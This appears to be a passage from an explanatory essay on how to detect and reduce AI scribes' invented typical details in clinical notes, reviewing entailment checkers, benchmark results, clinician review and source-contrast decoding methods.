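The last step is easy to skip. In the clinic transcript, the doctor offers a chest X-ray and the patient declines. A program that searches the transcript for "chest X-ray" will find the offer and may accept the statement "Chest X-ray ordered" because the words match.

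A passage can also support only part of a claim. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that links statements in a summary of sworn testimony to lines in the transcript. In one example, the summary values a life insurance policy at $10 million. The testimony contains the amount but doesn't specify life insurance, so the program marks the citation as insufficient. The transcripts average about 3,760 lines, so such links could save lawyers considerable searching. Farzi and colleagues did not test whether the links help lawyers catch more errors.

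Splitting a text into claims can introduce errors. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), a model split a summary containing a sentence that listed several tests and several medical conditions the tests had ruled out. The model extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot show. The splitter also has to keep "if" clauses, because "return if the cough persists" is a different instruction from "return".

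The procedure checks only what the output says, so it can't find omissions. Models that read a transcript and a note and look for problems have a similar weakness. In a companion study that Fox and colleagues describe, where 0.5 is chance, such models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling clean notes from notes with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the fault was missing content.

### Textual entailment

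In textual entailment, a text entails a claim if someone who accepts the text would conclude that the claim is true, and contradicts it if they would conclude that it is false. Otherwise the claim is neutral. These outcomes correspond to the labels "supported", "contradicted" and "not found".

A text entails more if the reader may assume that events went as usual, so a check for script-completion confabulation must exclude that assumption. If a source says only that John paid for his lasagna, it doesn't entail that he ate it. The check can still allow paraphrase, such as "hypertension" for "high blood pressure", because the two terms mean the same thing.

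Suppose a second model writes a five-sentence note about the invented clinic visit.

| Sentence in the note | What the transcript contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Dry cough for three weeks, no fever. | The patient says both | Supported |
| The cough is due to lisinopril. | The doctor explains that lisinopril can cause a cough | Not found |
| Switched from lisinopril to losartan 50 mg daily. | The doctor makes the switch, but nobody mentions a dose | Switch supported, dose not found |
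| Chest X-ray planned. | The doctor offers one, the patient declines | Contradicted |
| No known drug allergies. | Nobody mentions allergies | Not found |

The second sentence is close to supported. The doctor stopped the drug, so he presumably suspects it, and "possibly due to lisinopril" would be fine. The third sentence shows why splitting matters, because only half of it is real and a checker that gives each sentence one label has to call all of it right or wrong. The invented half is the dose, which looks as normal as the rest because 50 mg a day is a common starting dose of losartan.

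### Why typical additions are hard to catch

Models are worse at noticing that a claim is missing from a source than at noticing that the source contradicts it. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) measured this difference with PARCEL, a set of 3,396 artificial claims about decisions of New York's highest court. The claims imitate the short explanations that lawyers put in brackets after a citation. A quarter are supported by the decision, half contradict it, and a quarter are absent from it. Some of the absent claims add a plausible procedural detail, such as the length of a defendant's sentence, the date of a motion or the name of the trial judge.

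Seven models received the full decision with one claim at a time. The table gives their average answers.

| Correct label | Answered "supported" | Answered "refuted" | Answered "not found" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 97.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Refuted (contradicted) | 4.3% | 94.3% | 1.4% |
| Not found | 15.4% | 5.4% | 79.2% |

The models accepted claims that were missing from the decision more than three times as often as claims that contradicted it. Much of this gap comes from one weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, which accepted 49% of the missing claims. Without it, the average for missing claims falls to about 10%, still more than twice the rate for contradicted claims. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of the seven models, accepted only 3.7% of missing claims and 3.4% of contradicted ones. But Demir and Canbaz also used that model in building the benchmark, which may have made the claims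 easier for it.

Average accuracy on the procedural details was 81%, or 89% without Llama. These details only partly resemble script completion, because readers expect a decision to mention a trial judge but no particular name is typical. A detail with a usual value, such as "daily", might be harder to catch, and PARCEL doesn't test that separately.

The difference arises partly because a single passage can show that a claim is supported or contradicted, but a checker has to search the whole source before it can say that a claim isn't there. With a long record, software usually retrieves only the passages that best match the claim. A search for "denies chest pain" might return an irrelevant remark about a chest X-ray and miss the relevant "no tightness or anything like that". In *VeriFact*, the number of retrieved facts affected accuracy more than any other setting. Results were still improving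 at 50 facts per claim, the most the researchers' hardware allowed.

The checking model may also share the writing model's biases. If both learned from similar notes, both give "lungs clear" a high probability before checking the source. Demir and Canbaz examined the 27 claims that at least six of the seven models got wrong, and found that the models often relied on legal knowledge instead of the text of the court decision. One claim described an appeal over "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gives only the statute number, section 600 (2) (a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law, but most of the models answered "supported".

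I think that label is debatable, because the claim describes in plain English what the statute covers, much as "metformin" names the drug in a box of Glucophage. It could be false of this defendant only if the law were different. But the example shows models drawing on knowledge from outside the source, and the same habit would do harm if that knowledge were about what usually happens instead of what a term means.

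*VeriFact* is more reassuring on this point, since the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the summaries and checked them. In one summary, it wrote that a man with an infected bile duct had arrived with vomiting, which his record doesn't mention. It also wrote that he needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but the nurses' notes show that the tube was for a procedure. Both details are typical of such cases, and the checking step flagged both. This example shows that a model can catch its own typical additions, but not how often it does.

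Finally, a checker can accept a typical addition as a reasonable inference. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had a model check notes from 100 consultations under two sets of rules. The average hallucination rate was 35.2% when the model had to flag everything nobody had explicitly said, and 9.1% when the rules accepted reasonable medical inferences and the model could consult medical reference data. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

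Some of that drop is legitimate, because a literal checker may flag medical terms that just translate the patient's words. But the looser rules also accept standard summary phrases, such as "in no acute distress" when the vital signs are normal. These phrases are boilerplate, so the checker would approve some of the statements that most need checking. The rules still reject any test or procedure that nobody mentioned.

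Diagnoses are a harder case. The looser rules allow "likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) for a patient who describes burning stomach pain and takes antacids, even if the doctor never names the condition. That could be useful as a suggestion to the doctor, but in the assessment section of a signed note, it reports a conclusion the doctor may not have reached.

The close match with the human annotators supports the looser rules less than it seems to, because two reviewers can flag the same share of statements without flagging the same ones. The work also comes from the research group of a company that sells clinical documentation software and benefits from a lower rate.

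### Agreement with clinicians

Chung and colleagues built VeriFact, a program that checks a summary of a hospital stay against the rest of the patient's record. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the final version of their test data, which has 13,070 statements from summaries of 100 patients' stays. Doctors wrote one summary for each patient and Llama wrote another. Three clinicians labelled every statement as supported, not supported (contradicted or only partly supported) or not addressed, and a majority vote settled most disagreements.

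Fox and colleagues, citing the published study, report that VeriFact's best configuration agreed with the clinicians on 93.2% of statements from the model-written summaries. The earlier preprint reported 92.7%, compared with 88.5% agreement among clinicians, and suggested that VeriFact outperforms the average clinician.

The program's 92.7% is for whole sentences, on which clinicians agreed with one another 84.7% of the time. The clinicians' 88.5% is for single claims, on which the program scored 88.8%. Both program scores measure agreement with a majority verdict, while the clinicians' scores measure agreement with each other. A clinician would probably agree with the majority more often than with a single colleague, so the study doesn't show that the program is better.

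A checker can also have high overall agreement and still miss unsupported statements, because most statements in such summaries are supported. In the summary of the man with the infected bile duct, VeriFact labelled 27 of 30 claims supported. A checker that approved every claim would agree with 90% of those labels without flagging any of the other three.

In one of its best configurations, VeriFact never labelled a sentence from a model-written summary "not addressed". It tended to use "not supported" instead. It could still flag a problem, but a reader couldn't tell from the label whether the record contradicted the sentence or didn't mention it.

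Clinicians had trouble with the same cases. Agreement was only 34% on claims from model-written summaries that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported", and 31% on those that at least one had labelled "not addressed". When one of three reviewers disagrees with the other two, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, or 33%, so these figures suggest that all three clinicians rarely agreed that a claim lacked support.

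### How instructions change the count

Fox and colleagues tested how much a reviewer's instructions affect the number of errors it finds. They had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 possible errors that a model had proposed in 115 notes from their census of AI scribes, under two sets of instructions. The strict instruction was to reject a proposed error if rejecting it was at all defensible. The lenient one was to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record, even if minor or arguable. The notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same.

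| Reviewer | Instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction turned 902 rejected errors into upheld ones, and no upheld errors became rejected. Changing the model had a smaller effect but still doubled the share of notes with an error.

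Fox and colleagues conclude that neither 9.3% nor 79.0% is the true rate. The two instructions test for partly different things, so the gap between the rates doesn't measure uncertainty about how many statements lack support. The panel in the third row upheld 4.3% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. A doctor might well want to move such text, but a statement in the wrong section can still be fully supported.

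A published error rate therefore means little without the instructions behind it. Those instructions can even change how products rank. Under the strict instruction, the highest share of upheld errors among the three scribes was about four and a half times the lowest. Under the lenient one, it was 1.2 times the lowest, and two of the scribes swapped places in the ranking.

A hospital that wants to compare scribes should run all their notes through the same reviewer with the same instructions, and ideally repeat the check with a second set of instructions. This is probably affordable, since the model calls for the census's 565 notes cost about $530. For script-completion confabulation, the instructions should also specify whether a standard phrase or a likely inference counts as support, because that decision can change the rate as much as it did for Vachhani and colleagues.

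### When most flags are false

When errors are rare, even a fairly accurate checker raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 15 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, close to the rate of 1.47% of sentences that Asgari and colleagues found. Suppose also that the checker flags 90% of the unsupported claims (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the supported ones (its specificity).

Correct flags: 15 × 0.90 = 13.5

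False alarms: 985 × 0.05 ≈ 49.3

The checker raises about 63 flags, and about 14 of them (22%) are right. It misses one or two unsupported claims.

Better specificity would help far more than better sensitivity. Catching all 15 errors would add only one or two correct flags, whereas raising specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to about ten and make 58% of the flags correct. When about one claim in five was unfaithful, 91% of FaithDetector's flags were correct. By the same arithmetic, that share would fall to about 37% if only 15 claims in 1,000 were unfaithful.

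The flags still save a lot of work. For the preprint, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours giving three labels to each of 13,290 statements, which is roughly two and a half minutes per label. At that pace, checking 1,000 claims by hand would take about 41 hours, while checking 63 flags would take about two and a half hours.

This only works if the person who checks the flags rejects the false ones. The two clinicians who reviewed samples from the scribe census accepted nearly every item, including those the panel had already rejected. They may have been right, but people may also tend to accept a flag once they see it, and the study design can't distinguish between these explanations. A reviewer who accepted all 63 flags in the example would delete or question 49 supported statements to fix 14 unsupported ones.

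### How well people catch these errors

Health services rely heavily on the clinician who signs the note to check it. Fox and colleagues explain that in Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation is not classed as a medical device because a clinician reviews the summary. Yet there is little direct evidence on how often clinicians notice when a note includes a typical step that never happened.

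*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a check of 50 drafts, one of which contained invented content: a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each used that draft to write a discharge note. Five removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced left it in. One error is too few to estimate how often physicians catch invented treatments, but it shows that a plausible step in an emergency visit, such as a splint, can be left in the note as done even after a physician has edited the draft.

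Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, studied how resident physicians edit summaries of hospital stays. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, the pilot covered 100 admissions, and residents changed a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior physicians flagged more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones. If residents had edited the AI drafts less because those drafts were better, we would expect senior physicians to flag fewer inaccuracies in them. The result fits automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook its mistakes.

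*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a stronger test of automation bias, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. But reading a mammogram takes judgment, whereas a doctor who has just seen a patient should remember whether she examined his chest. The suggestions were also wrong for 12 of the last 40 images, far more often than sentences are in most audited notes.

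Clinicians reviewing notes unaided seem to find fewer errors than software does. Fox and colleagues cite a company's study of its own product, *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes* (Bergman, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the reviewer's extra findings may be false alarms, so the gap doesn't measure how many errors the clinicians missed. In another study by Bergman and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect.

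Limited time also makes checking harder. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. Notes in the mock consultations that Asgari and colleagues studied averaged 29 sentences, so 4.5 minutes would allow about nine seconds per sentence. A clinician who was at the visit doesn't have to search a record, so that may be enough time to catch an obvious error, but it leaves little time to consider whether the patient really denied chest pain.

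The same review gives a much more encouraging figure for speech-recognition notes, where human checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. I doubt the reduction would be as large for script-completion confabulation. A misheard word often alerts the reader by making the sentence nonsensical, but an invented step fits the rest of the note. The review adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

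### When the source is incomplete or wrong

A claim-by-claim check is limited by its source. If a clinician examines a patient's chest without describing the findings aloud, they won't be in the transcript, so even a correct checker will label a true "lungs clear" as not found. An expert quoted by The Hospitalist warns that AI-written notes systematically underrepresent findings that "the clinician notices but does not narrate". A checker that deleted every claim without support in the transcript would leave out even more of these findings.

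For this reason, a "not found" result should lead to a question for the doctor, such as "The recording contains no chest examination. Did you do one?" If she did, she can add the finding, and the note then rests on her own account. In a hospital, test orders, medication logs and other records may settle the question without her.

The doctors' summaries in the VeriFact data show how much an incomplete source can matter. The doctors had spoken to patients and colleagues and could read notes from other wards, most of which the test data leave out. Even with the two unsupported labels counted as one, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians on only about 79% of claims from these summaries. Chung and colleagues expect accuracy to fall in the same way when a doctor edits an AI draft and adds facts missing from the record.

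A faulty source can cause the opposite error by supporting a false claim. VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, including mistakes later corrected in a newer note. If a signed note describes an examination that never happened, that description becomes part of the record, and a checker will later find it as support for the false claim.

Interpreters can introduce errors before a scribe writes the note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested whether two scribes carried such errors into their notes, using five scripted medical visits in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter mistakes. If a patient says in Spanish that she takes a tablet every other day, and the interpreter says "every day", a note with "daily" would match the English half of the conversation. A checker could catch the error only if it also compared the note with what the patient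 said in Spanish.

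## Comparing the output with and without the source

Checking each claim against the source can show that "denies chest pain" is unsupported, but not why the model wrote it. Removing the source helps explain why, as it did in the tests with missing images. If the model is just as likely to write the phrase without the transcript, the phrase probably came from the prior.

The following score measures the difference:

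score = log p(statement | source, task) − log p(statement | task)

The task is the request to write a note of a visit for a cough, and p is the probability that the model gives the statement. With natural logarithms, a score of 2 means the source makes the statement about seven times as likely. A score of zero means the source doesn't change the statement's probability, and a negative score means it makes the statement less likely.

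Suppose a model gives these probabilities to four statements about the invented clinic visit.

| Statement | With the transcript | Without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes lisinopril every other day | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| Takes lisinopril daily | 0.60 | 0.95 | −0.46 |
| No fever | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Denies chest pain | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

"Every other day" scores high because the model would rarely write it without the patient's words. "Daily" has a negative score but is still the more probable of the two doses, so the model would usually write it. A negative score is a clear warning, because the source is evidence against what the model wrote.

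Scores near zero are harder to interpret. The patient said that she had no fever, but "no fever" scores almost as low as the invented "denies chest pain". A probability can't exceed 1, so a statement with a probability of 0.90 without the source can't score more than 0.11, however clearly the patient says it. A low score for a routine finding shows only that the source barely changed the finding's probability, and the source may still support it.

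Earlier text in the note can also hide the source's influence. If a note gives the dose as "every other day" and repeats it in the plan, the model can predict the second mention from the first, so the second scores near zero even though the transcript supports it.

### Detectors based on the comparison

In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) used the two probabilities to classify names, dates, numbers and similar items in news summaries. BART, an early language model, had written 800 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The researchers labelled 2,838 items by hand and found that about 30% did not follow from the article, although roughly half of those were true. Their classifier used each item's probability with and without the article, and whether the item appeared in the article.

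The classifier identified unsupported items with 93.1% accuracy, but checking whether the item appeared in the article was almost as accurate, at 92.9%. The probabilities helped more in judging whether an item was true, raising accuracy from 81.3% to 91.0%.

This method would probably work badly for script-completion confabulation. The false items in the news summaries mostly had a low probability both with and without the article, whereas "lungs clear" has a high probability in both cases. In that respect it resembles the true additions, such as the title "European Commission President" for a man the article calls only "Mr Juncker". Cao and colleagues also found that many true additions had a high probability under a model trained on BBC summaries but a low one under a model trained on other news. So even the probability with the source can reflect patterns learned in training.

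More recent detectors examine what happens inside a model. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) compares a model's next-word predictions when it has the relevant documents with its predictions when it has random ones. It combines this comparison with a measure of how late in the model's layers the model settles on a word, and treats settling late as a sign that the model is using knowledge from training.

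*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) runs a finished answer through an open model twice, with and without the source documents, and compares the model's internal state at each word. A classifier trained on answers with labelled errors uses this comparison to estimate which words lack support. The method also accounts for words that depend on the source only through earlier words in the answer, such as the repeated dose.

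Both studies used RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which people marked the unsupported passages, and HalluRAG, a set of answers that GPT-4o labelled sentence by sentence. For comparison, *SIRIN* (2026) tested models that read the documents and the output and judged whether the two matched. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen faulty item above a randomly chosen sound one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

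| Method | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | RAGTruth, whole outputs | 0.74–0.86 |
| Yeh and colleagues | HalluRAG, whole answers | 0.92–0.99 |
| Furumai and colleagues | RAGTruth questions, single words | 0.92–0.94 |
| Furumai and colleagues | RAGTruth questions, whole answers | 0.89–0.91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as a judge, in *SIRIN* | RAGTruth, whole outputs | 0.82–0.89 |
| Qwen3-4B trained as a judge, in *SIRIN* | RAGTruth, whole outputs | 0.92–0.94 |

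The rows cover different tasks and models, so small differences mean little. But the table gives no reason to think that removing the source detects errors better than having a trained model read the source. The method by Furumai and colleagues does show where in the answer the problem is, but its average precision on RAGTruth was only 0.55 to 0.59, so many of the words it flags are supported. Unsupported words are rare, which leads to false alarms here as it does in claim-by-claim checking.

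Yeh and colleagues average their score over the whole output, so one invented examination in a note of 29 sentences would hardly change it. None of these tests gives separate results for typical statements, which should be the hardest to detect. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) offers some indirect evidence that typical statements matter. In its question-answering tests, answers made of very common phrases were often hallucinated, which the paper attributes to memorised or templated patterns.

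### Context-aware decoding

The same comparison can change what a model writes. In context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, the software calculates the probabilities for the next word with and without the source. It then multiplies each word's probability with the source by the ratio of the two, raised to a power α:

new weight = p(with source) × [p(with source) / p(without source)]^α

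Combining the terms gives:

new weight = p(with source)^(1+α) / p(without source)^α

The software rescales the weights so they add up to 100%. When α is zero, nothing changes. A larger α more strongly favors words that the source makes more likely. The table applies the formula to the two doses, with α set to 1.

| Dose | With the transcript | Without it | New weight | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
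| Daily | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60² / 0.95 = 0.38 | 11% |
| Every other day | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40² / 0.05 = 3.20 | 89% |

Before the correction, "daily" was more likely than the patient's real dose, but now the real dose is more likely. With α at 0.5, "every other day" would get a probability of about 70%.

The odds formula for prior and source shows why this can work. In the earlier example, a model that used only the square root of the evidence gave "daily" a probability of 76%. Setting α to 1 squares the evidence the model used, which brings "daily" back down to 9%. But if the model already makes full use of the transcript, the same setting counts the evidence twice.

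Shi and colleagues set α to 0.5 for news summaries and to 1 for tests in which the prompt conflicts with the prior. One of these tests, NQ-Swap, replaces the answer in a document with another name and checks whether the model gives the new name. Another, MemoTrap, includes requests such as one for a quotation that starts with "Better late than" and ends in "early". With the correction, the accuracy of LLaMA 30B rose from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap and from 25.8% to 50.6% on MemoTrap. Summaries by all eight models also scored higher on automatic measures of factual accuracy.

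One of those summaries comes close to script completion. An article reported the death of an Irish actor, and the ordinary summary added that he was "aged 82". The passage gave no age, but reports of a death usually do. With context-aware decoding, the model instead named the television series that had made him famous.

The article contained other details that could replace the age, but a transcript without an examination may contain nothing to replace "lungs clear". Shi and colleagues point out that if the source has no effect on the probabilities, neither does the correction, whatever the value of α. The method can therefore help with a gap only if the gap lowers the model's probability for the missing step. In the earlier calculation, the transcript's silence lowered the probability of an examination from 90% to 64%. With α at 1, the correction would lower it to 26%.

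### Masking parts of the prompt

Context-aware decoding removes the whole source, so it doesn't show which detail the model neglected. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang and colleagues propose CoDA, a method that searches for that detail by masking parts of the prompt one at a time. In one example, a model was asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning and answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. If masking "African" hardly changes the predictions, the word probably had too little influence.

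To decide this, CoDA compares the probability of each plausible next word under the full and the masked prompt. Words that become less likely when the detail is present lower the total, and words that are plausible only when it is present raise it. If the total is positive, CoDA treats the detail as suppressed. It then chooses the next word mainly by the ratio of the word's probability under the full prompt to its probability under the masked prompt. This ratio is 0.40/0.05 = 8 for "every other day" and 0.60/0.95 = 0.63 for "daily".

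| Test | Model | Ordinary decoding | CoDA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap, proverbs | Llama 2 7B | 28.8% | 41.9% | 13.1 |
| NQ-Swap | Llama 2 7B | 8.5% | 26.8% | 18.3 |
| Overshadowing, artificial sentences | Mistral 7B | 21.6% | 49.5% | 27.9 |

These are the largest gains on each benchmark. On other parts of MemoTrap, the gains were as small as 5.5 points. Even after the improvement, Llama 2 gave the wrong answer to nearly three quarters of the NQ-Swap questions. The study did not compare CoDA with context-aware decoding, so it doesn't show whether finding the particular detail works better than removing the whole source.

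### Where the correction fails

A correction that penalises usual answers can reduce accuracy when the usual answer is right. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, tested context-aware decoding with α set to 1 on several open models. For Llama 3 8B, it raised accuracy on NQ-Swap from 47.2% to 56.0%, but lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions, from 88.6% to 55.8%.

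The harm varies by model. In another test, where the documents agreed with what the models had learned, accuracy fell by an average of 13.6 points across four models. Mistral 7B accounted for nearly all of the drop, falling from 75.9% to 22.9%, while two of the other three improved slightly.

Zhou and colleagues therefore train a classifier to predict whether a question involves a conflict, and apply the correction only when it predicts one. With this change, Llama 3 reached 65.3% on NQ-Swap and kept 88.0% on TriviaQA. A clinic note is a harder case because it mixes usual and unusual details, so the software would have to run this check many times within one document.

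Rare words cause another problem, because a small change in a tiny probability can produce a large ratio. For example, a different patient has had a cough for three weeks and does take lisinopril daily. Without the transcript, the model gives "daily" a probability of 0.95 and "three" 0.001. With the transcript, "daily" falls to 0.90, and "three" rises to 0.05 only because the transcript contains "three weeks". With α at 1, the new weights are 0.90²/0.95 = 0.85 for "daily" and 0.05²/0.001 = 2.5 for "three". The note might then say that she takes lisinopril three times a week.

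CoDA limits this risk by considering only words with at least 1% of the top word's probability. That excludes extremely unlikely words, but not "three". Some newer methods adjust the strength of the correction according to how much the two sets of probabilities differ. *CoCoA* (2025) argues that one common way of measuring this can't distinguish meaningful differences from noise.

The correction also takes more computing, since the model has to predict every word twice. The total is less than double when the source is long, because the second calculation leaves the source out. CoDA needs a further calculation for each detail it masks, which could mean much more computing for a long transcript.

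Many users can't apply these methods because, as *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) points out, models available only through a provider's interface don't allow methods that need access to their internal workings. An open model can still be used to examine a finished note, as in the work of Yeh and colleagues and Furumai and colleagues, but it can't correct the note while the commercial model is writing it. The two models may also differ in what they treat as typical.

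### Deleting or reversing one detail

A simpler test needs no probabilities. The user changes one detail in the source, has the model write the document many times, and counts how often the statement still appears. The test also helps with the routine findings that score near zero, because it shows whether the model would have written them regardless of what the source said.

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether "no fever" in its notes depends on what patients say. It prepares five versions of the invented transcript and has the model write 50 notes from each. The results might look like this.

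| Version of the transcript | Notes with "no fever" | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "a dry cough for three weeks, but no fever" | 48 of 50 | 87–99% |
| Deleted: "a dry cough for three weeks" | 31 of 50 | 48–74% |
| Reversed: "a dry cough for three weeks and a slight fever" | 4 of 50 | 3–19% |
| Control: original without the goodbyes | 47 of 50 | 84–98% |
| Control: "no fever" reworded as "my temperature's been normal" | 49 of 50 | 90–100% |

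The model usually reports a fever correctly when the patient mentions one. When nobody mentions fever, 62% of the notes still say there was none, so the model often reports the usual finding without a source for it. In the four notes that say there was no fever even though the patient reported a slight one, the model replaced what the patient said with the usual finding.

The original note is correct, but a reader can learn little from it. "No fever" appears in 96% of notes when the patient denies having one and in 62% when nobody mentions fever, so a denial makes the statement only about 1.5 times as likely. If half of all patients denied having a fever and nobody raised the subject with the other half, only about 61% of the "no fever" statements would be supported.

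The controls matter because any edit might change the output. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, showed this with a related method for finding omissions. They changed one fact in a meeting transcript and measured how much the probability of a fixed summary fell, expecting a larger drop if the summary included the fact. When they deleted the relevant fact, the size of the drop separated complete from incomplete summaries with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79 across four models. Deleting an unrelated passage gave 0.49 to 0.53, about the 0.5 expected from guessing.

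Rewording was a bigger problem. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of rewording that kept the meaning, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.62, so much of their signal came from wording. Counting statements in new notes may be less sensitive to wording, because a small shift in probability often leaves the statement unchanged, but confirming that requires the reworded control.

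The edits also have to be consistent. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026), which edits medical cases in a similar way, changes every repetition of a fact and any statement that directly conflicts with the new version. In the clinic transcript, a fair test would have to remove both "every other day" and "Daily makes me dizzy", because the second phrase alone still suggests an unusual dose.

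An invented statement such as "denies chest pain" has no matching detail in the source to delete, so the user has to add one, for example by having the patient say, "My chest hurts when I cough." If the denial then disappears, the model was filling a gap. If it stays, the model will also contradict what the patient said.

The person counting the statements should not know which version a note came from, and should decide in advance which wordings to count, such as "afebrile" or "denies fever". The model should run with the clinic's usual settings. If those settings make it always choose the most probable word, 50 runs may produce nearly identical notes and provide little more evidence than one run.

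When the output varies, 50 notes per version give about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 75% in how often the statement appears. Detecting smaller effects takes more notes. If the statement never appears in 50 notes, its true rate could still be as high as 7%.

However, 250 notes based on one visit show only how the model handles that visit. To draw a conclusion about coughs in general, the clinic would do better to use 20 or more different transcripts with about ten notes per version. It should then compare the versions within each transcript, because ten notes from the same visit are not ten independent cases.
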